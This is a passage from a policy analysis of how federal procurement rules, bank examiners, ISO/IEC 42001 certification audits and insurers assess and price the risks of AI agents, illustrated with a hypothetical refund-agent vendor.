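| Coverage | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Exemptions | None listed | LLMs in common commercial products; incidental LLM functions | Contractor's internal use; LLM functions the government does not need or use |
| Duties of other suppliers | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate flow-down clauses for four roles | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data |
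| "Unbiased AI principles" | "Commercial efforts" to follow them | Contractor must ensure the LLM follows them | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs of removing the system | The same, with a cap and a chance to fix the problem first | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

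GSA's final clause drops the four roles, which had lasted about three months. It passes duties to subcontractors that handle government data and perform AI design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring. An appendix to the AI RMF uses the same names for four tasks, so the clause still uses NIST's vocabulary. A vendor could learn from the clause which of its suppliers to bind, but not how to measure risk.

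GSA also narrowed the exemption for everyday software. Under the June draft, an AI assistant inside a word processor could fall outside the clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, complained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that GSA had not defined "common commercial product" and asked it to exempt all AI features in commercial products. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected disputes over which LLM functions counted as incidental. The final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with LLM features, which may well be where most civil servants encounter AI.

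### What a supplier has to show

GSA's most detailed terms concern data. Under the March draft, the vendor could not train models on campers' messages and had to keep them separate from other customers' data, limit and log human access, and delete everything when the contract ended. The technology blogger Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the final clause requires the contractor to delete fine-tuned model weights and backups and to document the deletion in writing.

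The agency can also ask for a record of what an agent did. For a refund, the record might show that the agent looked up the booking, checked the cancellation date and paid. GSA warns in the clause that such a record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but it would still help the agency find out which refunds went wrong.

The March draft names the AI RMF in its list of documents that the government may request. The list includes system documentation "consistent with" the framework, such as a system card (a report on a system's abilities, tests and limits). It also includes known biases, performance metrics and the supplier's methods for testing bias. But GSA asked only for "existing commercial documentation", so the vendor that reads 50 conversations could submit its one page without running another test, though the agency would see how brief the documentation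 was.

The phrase "unbiased AI principles" comes from President Trump's July 2025 executive order, which directed agencies to buy only LLMs that follow those principles. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance to carry out the order. According to Crowell & Moring, the guidance imposed transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors and directed agencies to revise their purchasing policies. GSA's clause follows from that guidance.

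GSA's drafts set out two principles, that AI must be truthful when users ask for facts and that it must be neutral and nonpartisan. In March GSA gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma" that a system must not favour, but it dropped the example in June. The June wording was otherwise stricter, because contractors had to ensure that the LLM followed the principles, rather than only make commercial efforts.

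The supplier coalition objected that no current LLM can guarantee truthful answers and that "neutral" has no objective test. It also argued that a model's neutrality depends mostly on its training, so a company like the example vendor could configure everything correctly and still be liable for the developer's choices. The coalition asked GSA for testable criteria or a reference to an established evaluation framework. This was a sensible request, but GSA relaxed the duty instead of naming a test. Contractors must now use reasonable efforts to have the LLM prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty.

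Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, notes that contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA has cut the list of principles from the clause. Contractors would have to find the principles elsewhere to know what to test.

### The government as tester

The government reserves the right to run its own automated tests of a contractor's LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It can test the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the means to do so. The campsite agency, for example, could send 2,000 invented refund requests to the vendor's agent and count the wrong payments, and it would learn far more from this than from a certificate or a questionnaire.

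GSA specifies who tests a model and what the consequences are, but it names no benchmark and sets no pass mark. The government can suspend the system, and if it terminates an order for cause, the contractor may have to pay for removing the system, up to $100,000 on a $400,000 order. The government has no duty to test, so an agency could use the system for years without testing it, relying on the vendor's claims.

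Under the March draft, the government owned its benchmarks and methods, did not have to reveal them, and could decide whether to share the results. Secrecy makes it harder for a vendor to tune its agent to the test, but also harder to prepare for the test or argue that it was unfair. The June draft partly addressed this for the neutrality rules by requiring the government to disclose enough for a contractor to understand a finding against it.

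GSA's terms cover model changes, which the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 leave mostly to the firm. Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days if the new model is a major version and 15 days if it is a minor one. If the contractor identifies a material change that degrades performance or weakens safeguards, it must report the change within seven days and describe how it evaluated it.

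The example vendor does not control when its developer retires a model, but it must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. Zava gives a current case in which Anthropic told customers on 30 September that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. A vendor would have had time for a 30-day trial if it had acted at once, but not if it had left the notice unread for five weeks.

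Zava observes that the trial period is useful only to a buyer with tests to run, and recommends that private buyers copy the structure into their own contracts. If the chain of shoe shops did so, federal terms would spread into a contract unrelated to the government.

### Purchasing as a market channel

The strongest argument for government purchasing as a channel is its scale. Parker Poe warned in *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) that GSA's proposed clause could affect contractors' use of AI across the federal IT supply chain. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor cannot avoid it through its standard contract, and flow-down extends it to developers that never deal with GSA. GSA can enforce these terms without a regulator because it can suspend the product and end the contract.

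A developer's standard terms may conflict with GSA's, leaving a small vendor unable to comply with both. The coalition raised this problem, and GSA partly addressed it by asking only for best efforts in vetting subcontractors. Companies can also sell to agencies by other routes. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments, in which some companies warned that they might do so. Suppliers have an interest in predicting that strict terms will drive them away, so these warnings deserve some skepticism. Palantir, a data-analysis company and large government contractor, argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule and asked it to withdraw the proposal.

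The political criteria are a more serious weakness. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told Will that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the final wording still left officials some room to pressure vendors, though less than before. Officials can choose the benchmarks, so an agency can use the same clause to count wrong refunds or to reject a model for its answers about climate change.

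Purchasing terms can also change quickly. A vendor that sorted its suppliers into four roles in July no longer needed some of that work by October. A later administration could rescind the deviation without asking Congress. But the trial periods and the government's right to test in the final clause are close to those in the March draft, while GSA rewrote the neutrality terms each time. A new administration might therefore keep the right to test and change the benchmarks, which would be better than starting again.

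States also buy AI, and their rules need not follow federal ones. In September 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Executive Order N-12-23, which directed state agencies to build on the AI RMF in writing guidelines for buying and using generative AI. California is a large public buyer, but the order was addressed to its agencies, so it would affect vendors only when an agency put specific requirements into a tender.

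### From the bank examiner to the vendor

National banks are private buyers supervised by a public agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In late 2026, the OCC published a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, now officially called "super intelligence". The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems because the OCC has separate principles for other models.

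The framework has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Testing and third-party vendors fall under assurance, which the OCC describes as evidence that controls continue to work. Examiners look at how AI changes the risks a bank already manages, such as compliance failures and bad loans, and are not to treat it as a separate risk category.

The OCC's main principle is that controls could be stronger where failure or misuse would do more damage, even when the technology is simple. In its example, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By that reasoning, the example vendor's refund agent deserves close attention because it moves money.

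Suppose a national bank wants the agent to answer cardholders' questions and refund small fees. An examiner might ask what the agent may do and what would happen if it went wrong. The bank can answer from its own records that the agent may refund up to $50 and that staff handle anything larger. The examiner then asks how the bank knows the agent keeps to the limit, and whether anyone independent has checked.

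The bank didn't build the agent, so it asks the vendor how many attacks the vendor tried, how many succeeded, who ran them, and whether the bank can run its own. A vendor with 6,000 recorded attacks can reply the same day, but one that read 50 conversations has very little to send, and a careful bank would insist on more tests or choose another supplier.

The examiner may also ask what happens when the model changes. The vendor can't fully answer that either, so it passes the question to the developer, which may reply with a published system card. The vendor would have to run its attacks again to show that the agent still stays within the $50 limit.

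The bank has good reason to keep pressing its vendor because the bank answers to the OCC. An examiner can push the bank to correct a weakness, and in serious cases the OCC can take formal enforcement action. The vendor answers only to the bank, which can demand changes or end the contract. A bank also can't leave its supervisor as easily as a software company can stop selling to the government.

The OCC leaves much to judgement. It calls its considerations illustrative, tells examiners to take account of a bank's size and complexity, and expects to revise the framework regularly. One examiner might accept a vendor's summary of its tests while another might want the full results. The OCC points banks to their own risk management frameworks, which may or may not be based on the AI RMF.

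The OCC's criteria are much less political than GSA's because they start from what happens when an agent fails. The main drawback for other buyers is that examination findings are confidential. If an examiner found that a bank had accepted weak evidence about the refund agent, the bank might drop the vendor, and the shoe chain would never learn why.

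## How certification audits work and what they check

When a bank examiner asks whether anyone independent has checked the refund agent, the example vendor may offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The independent body that issued it checked how the vendor manages AI. Its auditors read test records and question the people who made them, but they don't run the agent themselves. The certificate's value to the bank therefore depends on the scope the vendor chose, the records the auditors sampled, and how much the auditors know about AI.

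### Scope and the Statement of Applicability

The vendor first chooses which activities its management system will cover, which affects the cost of the audit. ISO and IEC set baseline audit times in ISO/IEC 42006, their July 2025 standard for certification bodies. The baseline depends on the firm's role and on how many people work on its AI. If 20 of the vendor's 60 employees build or support the agent, the vendor needs 4.5 auditor days as a provider, according to *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the accounting firm Sensiba.

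If the vendor also includes its tool for sorting job applications in the audit, it counts as a user of AI as well as a provider, and the baseline audit for a client with multiple roles is 9.5 days. Certifiers can adjust these figures. Even so, the vendor could roughly halve its audit by leaving out this tool, which affects who gets an interview.

The vendor then writes its Statement of Applicability, the list of controls it has adopted or left out. It would probably adopt A.6.2.4, the control on verification and validation. For each control it adopts, it needs a procedure and records of staff following it. Certificates usually give only the statement's version number or date, so a customer who wants to know whether the vendor adopted A.6.2.4 has to ask for the statement.

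The vendor must also audit itself and have its managers review the results before the outside auditors arrive. At a company of 60, the internal auditor might be the finance manager or a hired consultant. The certification body is not allowed to do the internal audit.

### Stage 1 and stage 2

An initial audit has two stages, which KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Build trust in AI* (2025) calls a documentation audit and an implementation audit. In stage 1 the auditor reads the policies, the scope, the Statement of Applicability, the risk and impact assessments, and the internal audit results, looking for gaps that would make stage 2 pointless. *How Long Does ISO 42001 Take?*, a guide from the compliance-software company ISMS.online, puts this stage at one to three auditor days and allows two to four weeks afterwards to close the gaps.

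In stage 2 the auditor checks whether the vendor does what it wrote down. If stage 1 took one day, 3.5 days are left for seven clauses and as many as 38 controls, an average of about 37 minutes each. Auditors would probably spend longer on an agent that moves money, but they can only look at samples.

For the testing control, the auditor might pick five releases of the agent and ask to see the test record for each. The auditor could then ask the head of customer support who decided that a release was good enough, and compare the answer with the written criteria. The auditor could also look for the risk review that should have followed the developer's last model change. Training records, incident logs and management meeting minutes are evidence for other clauses.

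An audit based on samples can miss problems. Suppose the vendor made 40 releases in a year and has no test record for four of them. An auditor who picks five releases at random has a 57% chance of missing all four. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2025), a health-data security certificate for Google Cloud, includes a disclaimer that, because its audits rely on samples, the certifier gives no assurance about how well the organisation performs. That certificate covers a different standard, but an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor samples in the same way.

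If the auditor finds that a test record is missing, they report a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet the standard or the firm's own procedures. Certifiers class a nonconformity as major when it casts doubt on whether the management system works, and the firm must correct it before getting a certificate. For a minor one, such as a single missing record, the firm can normally submit a plan for correcting it instead. The plan might explain that an engineer released an urgent fix at night and propose changing the release software so that nobody can skip the test again. A firm that keeps correcting its problems will usually get its certificate.

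### Two vendors in front of the same auditor

The vendor that reads 50 conversations and the one that runs 6,000 attacks could both pass, because each has a written procedure, release criteria and records. The more thorough vendor's records also include the failures from its first run and the changes its engineers made. A good auditor would count that history in the vendor's favor, because it shows that the vendor finds and corrects problems.

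The thorough vendor also has more ways to fail. It promised to rerun every attack whenever the developer changes the model, so if it skipped a rerun even once, the auditor can record a nonconformity with the vendor's own procedure. The auditor can't record that nonconformity for the other vendor, which never promised reruns. A firm preparing for its first audit therefore has some reason to write procedures that promise less.

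The auditor's best argument against the 50 conversations is clause 9.1, which requires the firm to choose methods that give valid results. An auditor who knows some statistics could object that 50 conversations have about a 60% chance of missing a fault that affects one shopper in 100. But the auditor could not tell the vendor to run 6,000 attacks, because certifiers may not recommend specific solutions to clients. An auditor who knows less statistics would probably accept the written criterion.

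### After the certificate

Auditors return for two yearly surveillance audits during the certificate's three years, and a full recertification audit starts the next cycle. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, got its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*.

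With a year between audits, if the developer replaced the model a month after one, the example vendor could run its agent on the new model for 11 months before an auditor looked at how it had handled the change. Certifiers can carry out special audits between visits, and can suspend or withdraw a certificate or reduce its scope, so a customer should check whether a certificate is still in force. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* points customers to a public directory of its clients and their status. Other certifiers print a verification code on the certificate or answer enquiries.

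### Who checks the auditors

The accreditation bodies that approve certifiers include ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain, the RvA in the Netherlands and Accredia in Italy. Certifiers can legally work without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate.

All certifiers of management systems work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires certifiers to set criteria for their auditors' knowledge of AI methods, AI law and the client's line of business. Members of an audit team can have different parts of this knowledge. The team auditing the example vendor should understand both language models and retail, though one person could cover both. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), attributes the need for such criteria to "a new certification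 market".

Accredited certification is very new. ANAB accredited its first certifier for the standard, Schellman, in 2024. AWS was certified that November and Anthropic in January 2025, both at least six months before ISO and IEC published the AI-specific rules for auditors. ANAB accredited the German certifier DQS (2026) on 26 February 2026. On 10 March, BSI (2026) announced that it had become the first certifier accredited by all three of ANAB, UKAS and the RvA.

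Accreditors rely on documents too. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (April 2026), from India's accreditation body, NABCB, goes through the clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 so a reviewer can check them against a certifier's own documents. Accreditation bodies normally also watch some audits in person, which seems more likely to reveal an auditor who doesn't understand AI.

The new rules should make auditors more alike, but two certificates can still differ a great deal because each certified firm chooses its own scope and controls. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) makes a stronger claim, arguing that under the rules a certificate from one accredited body means the same as a certificate from another.

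### What real certificates cover

LL-C's *Certificate* (2026) for Auditdata, a Danish software company, covers only the use of AI to support software development and the improvement of products, to provide consulting and to run internal processes. The stated scope doesn't include any AI product that Auditdata sells. The certificate "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services", so the company can't put a certification mark on its software. LL-C's auditors were last on site on 2 April 2026, LL-C made its decision a week later, and the certificate runs until 8 April 2029.

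A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, an American automation software company, is much broader. It covers all the company's AI-based automation products, including its agents and both its own and third-party models. It also lists the departments involved, from engineering to legal. But A-LIGN warns that the certificate does not imply that any product or service is certified, and it forbids the use of its mark on products. ISO and IEC direct firms that want a mark for an AI product to a separate kind of scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, which can take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account but must also assess the product.

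Several companies that develop or host models have published what their certificates cover.

| Company | Published scope |
|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| IBM | The management system for its Granite language models |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
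| Salesforce | Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI |

The Google entry comes from Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, which also states that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* matters most to the example vendor because Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, competes with the vendor. A shoe chain comparing the two companies might prefer Salesforce for its certificate, though neither would have shown how often its agent pays the wrong refund.

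The scope of Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is harder to find. Anthropic lists the certification in a support article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API (which lets other firms' software use its models), but neither the article nor the Cloud Security Alliance registry entry gives the scope. Customers can request the documents through Anthropic's trust portal.

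If the example vendor builds on Claude, it should check the scope of Anthropic's certification. If the scope covered only running the commercial service, the vendor would learn little about how Anthropic trains and tests new models. It would learn more from a scope that included development, because auditors would have checked Anthropic's testing procedures and sampled the records. Either way, the vendor would have to look elsewhere for the test results, for example in Anthropic's system cards.

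It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The policy institute CEPA lists it among the certified companies, as does StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), a tracker entry based on a June check of OpenAI's trust site. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, shows which products its security and privacy audits cover and has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The text of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four other ISO standards but not this one. OpenAI may hold a certificate that it doesn't advertise there, so a buyer who needs one should ask for a copy.

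Microsoft includes OpenAI's models in its certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models. A vendor that buys an OpenAI model through Azure can therefore point to a certificate, but that certificate is for Microsoft's management system. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says that Copilot customers seeking certification can use Microsoft's certificate in their own assessment but must still hire an assessor for their own controls and implementation.

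Claims about certificates can also become exaggerated as writers repeat them. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, correctly write that IBM's certificate covers the management system for Granite. They add that the audit took under three months and found "zero non-conformities". Le Hors and Leist, in *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, claim only "zero major non-conformities", which leaves room for minor ones. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* then said that the models themselves "are ISO 42001 certified". It also wrongly named ISO as the certifier and said that Schellman had "assisted" IBM, though Schellman was the auditor and the rules bar auditors from assisting their clients.

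### The audited firm pays

The example vendor chooses its certifier and pays the fee. A certifier known for denying certification may lose clients to a more lenient one, and the customers who rely on the certificate have no say in the choice. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest.

ISO and IEC's rules on certifiers' impartiality deal mainly with the sale of advice. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not do their internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. It may give public training courses and, before the audit, check the scope and the client's readiness. Certifiers add their own safeguards, such as Schellman's independent impartiality committee.

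These rules matter because some firms sell both services. In one brochure, KPMG describes itself as an accredited certifier and also offers to find the gaps in a client's AI governance and design a tailored management system. The rules allow KPMG to do both, but not for the same client. In a footnote, KPMG warns that some of its services may not be permissible for firms it audits.

Consultants have more freedom than certifiers. E Com Security Solutions advertises help with ISO/IEC 42001 from the first assessment to the stage 2 audit, "typically completed within 2 weeks", and claims that every client has passed at the first attempt. That timeline is hard to reconcile with the ISMS.online guide, which allows at least three weeks for stage 1 and the corrections after it. A two-week-old management system would also have almost no records for a stage 2 auditor to sample, so a strict certifier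 would probably want to wait.

None of these safeguards changes who pays the auditor. There is good experimental evidence from pollution auditing that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations.

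ISO/IEC 42001 certification has no central fund to pay auditors and no random assignment of auditors to companies. A buyer as large as Microsoft could arrange both for its suppliers. Repeat checks would be harder, because two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a management review was thorough. They would work much better for model evaluation, since a second tester could send the same 6,000 attacks to the example vendor's agent and count the failures again.

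### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of faking its customers' compliance. The dispute mainly concerns ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. But similar firms now sell help with ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that Delve produced fake evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and sent customers to audit firms that approved whatever they received. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, the evidence for these allegations included 494 SOC 2 reports found through a spreadsheet that anyone could open. Delve's packages cost as little as $6,000 to $15,000, far below the usual price of an audit. On 28 March, a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos,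 according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*.

Delve denies the central claims. Infinity Compliance reported that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated". According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company attributed the similar wording of the reports to standard templates. Templates could explain identical descriptions of common controls, but not the more serious allegation that somebody wrote test results before the tests took place.

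Delve left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, and some customers said they were moving to competitors, but this doesn't prove that Delve fabricated evidence. Inc. named the AI company Lovable among the departing customers, though Lovable said it was not a Delve customer.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. The example vendor could face this liability if it had bought such a package in good faith and shown the result to the bank. It could protect itself by asking to meet the auditor, checking the auditor's accreditation, and being suspicious if the auditor never asks a difficult question.

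### What certification changed under older standards

Older ISO standards have existed long enough for researchers to compare certified firms with others. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel studied ISO 9001, the quality standard, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Certified firms were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Injury rates fell only slightly, and the total cost of injuries didn't fall.

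Terlaak and King, in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), found that American manufacturing plants grew faster after certification, and that operational improvements did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble finding out about their suppliers, so the certificate seems to have worked partly as a signal to buyers. Buyers of AI agents have the same trouble, so the example vendor could gain sales from a certificate even if its agent made as many mistakes as before.

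There is better evidence that the environmental standard, ISO 14001, leads to real change. Potoski and Prakash, in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the government regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for earlier emissions and compliance records. Firms that seek certification may still differ from others in ways that such comparisons don't capture, such as how much their managers care about pollution.

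Certification can also leave daily work almost unchanged. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), Boiral examined nine certified organisations and found that they had often adopted the standard ceremonially, keeping documents for the auditors while employees worked much as before. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it does show how it happens. A busy software company could easily treat its AI risk register the same way.

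Research on ISO/IEC 27001 is less useful here because much of it concerns share prices and profits, while a buyer would want to know whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches. It is too early to say for ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard is less than three years old and so no firm can have completed a three-year certification cycle.

The ISO 14001 result may not carry over to AI. American factories reported their emissions to the government whether or not they were certified, so researchers could measure the effect of certification, and managers knew that outsiders could see the numbers. Companies that sell AI agents have no general duty to report wrong refunds or successful attacks. Unless customers ask for those figures, a certified vendor's agent could get worse without the auditor, the bank or the shoe chain finding out.

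## How insurers price, limit or exclude AI risk

If the example vendor's agent starts paying wrong refunds a month after its audit, the certification body keeps its fee, but an insurer may have to pay for the refunds. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to care how well the vendor manages its AI. In 2026, however, insurers' clearest response to AI risk was to seek permission to exclude it. Underwriters, who decide whether and on what terms to insure an applicant, say they look at AI governance, but there is very little public evidence that a firm gets cheaper or better cover for using the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

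### How an insurer can change what a client does

Suppose the chain of shoe shops will sign only if the vendor has $5 million of technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O), which covers claims that a technology company's product or service failed. The questions on the insurance application may by themselves lead the vendor to fix a problem so that it doesn't have to answer "no". At-Bay's *Technology & Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) has an executive sign the answers and makes a misstatement grounds for rescission, which means the insurer can cancel the whole policy as if it had never existed.

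The insurer can also charge a careful vendor less, though a discount works only if it is worth more than the safeguard costs. On a $30,000 premium, a 10% discount is $3,000, which wouldn't pay for much testing. Policy conditions can be a stronger incentive. For example, the insurer could require the vendor to rerun its tests whenever the developer changes the model, and refuse a claim if the vendor had skipped a rerun.

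An exclusion removes cover no matter how careful the vendor is. Bearing its own losses may make the vendor more careful, but the exclusion gives it no reason to adopt a framework unless the insurer offers to drop the exclusion for doing so.

After a loss, an insurer can send lawyers and investigators. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers encourage or require a technical report on the cause before they settle a major claim, and use what they learn to improve their underwriting. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, so the paper's case for more AI insurance warrants some caution. The other contributors come from insurers, universities and AI companies.

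### The exclusions

Many business insurance policies never mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they dislike it because they never priced it.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. (It is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001.) In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, the basic business cover for injury and damage to other people. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from an association of insurance agents, lists what each one excludes.

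| Form | Where it applies | What it removes, if generative AI caused it |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | The whole general liability part | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Coverage B of that part only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | The separate part for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation. If the vendor's agent told a shopper that a named neighbour had stolen a parcel, and the neighbour sued, either of the first two forms would remove the cover. The definition of generative AI includes any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", so the agent clearly qualifies. General liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses, so wrong refunds, the vendor's most common problem, belong under tech E&O instead.

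W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An errors and omissions policy with that wording would be almost worthless to the vendor, whose whole product is an AI agent. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Berkley also excludes claims over a client's AI policies and procedures, so a vendor that broke its own AI policy would have no cover for the resulting claim either.

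Many other insurers have asked regulators for permission to use exclusions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 that filed in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax. It also cites an April news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Trout and colleagues add Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance to the list.

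A filing only gives an insurer the option to use the wording. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July 2026 Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the three standard forms, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Before the forms came out, a co-founder of Testudo, a firm that sells AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but he stood to gain if they did. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, also expects rapid adoption, though she thinks competition for clients may hold some insurers back.

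CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States. That is hard to accept without a count of the policies that contain an exclusion. Even so, the trend is towards less cover, and in July Verisk confirmed that it was also working on exclusions for AI agents.

Cover for AI risk varies by type of policy. According to *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, cyber insurance remains the most stable source of cover, and some insurers have confirmed that it includes deepfake fraud. Some tech E&O insurers now decline claims over AI outputs, while the broadest exclusions have appeared in management liability policies. Which policy applies often depends on how the person suing frames the claim. A job applicant rejected by a vendor's sorting tool would probably allege discrimination, which falls under employment practices cover, so even a good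 tech E&O policy wouldn't help the vendor.

Insurers' practice varies just as much in Britain. In *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, a broker told Sellers that some cyber insurers cover AI risk up to the policy's full limit, while one or two cap it at about £250,000.

### Why a shared model frightens insurers

An insurer doesn't need to know which clients will have losses, as long as the losses don't all happen at once. If it covers 1,000 firms that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, its expected loss is $10 million a year.

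Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the losses are independent, about ten firms will claim in a typical year. The standard deviation of total claims, a measure of how far they usually fall from the average, is $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3.1 million. An insurer with $20 million available could pay every claim in more than 99% of years.

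Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model and a single fault in it causes every loss. Each firm still has a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and the expected total loss is still $10 million. But the firms now all claim in the same year, on average one year in 100. In that year the insurer with $20 million would owe $1 billion. The standard deviation of the total loss is $1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $99.5 million.

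Selling more policies solves the problem only when losses are independent. Increasing the number of independent clients from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation from 31% of the expected loss to 10%. If all clients use the same model, it stays at almost ten times the expected loss, however many clients the insurer adds. Spreading the original 1,000 clients evenly over three models that fail independently would still leave a standard deviation of about $57 million.

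Three models is a realistic number, since Trout and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. The real risk is less extreme than the calculation suggests, because each company offers several models with different weaknesses and most application developers keep a second company's model as a backup. An insurer therefore takes on less risk with a vendor that can switch models.

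For now, insurers limit this risk by setting low policy limits and excluding large failures at the model developer. Trout and colleagues think the most workable approach today is to exclude losses caused by faults in a developer's model, including hallucinations. That would protect the insurer but could leave the example vendor without cover when its agent invents a refund rule. The vendor and its insurer might also argue for months about whether the model or the vendor's own instructions caused the error, which is difficult to settle without detailed logs. The developer is unlikely to cover the uninsured loss. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims.

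Insurers also collect little data on how clients use AI, so most answers in a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, which CSIS quotes, rested on opinion. This lack of data leads to adverse selection, where firms with the riskiest agents are the keenest to buy cover, and moral hazard, where a firm may take less care once it has cover.

The size of a typical loss is unclear too. CSIS compares the CAD 812 that Air Canada lost when its chatbot misstated a refund policy with a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries. It also includes Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, but that is a different kind of loss and a poor guide to what a chatbot's false statement might cost.

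### What underwriters ask

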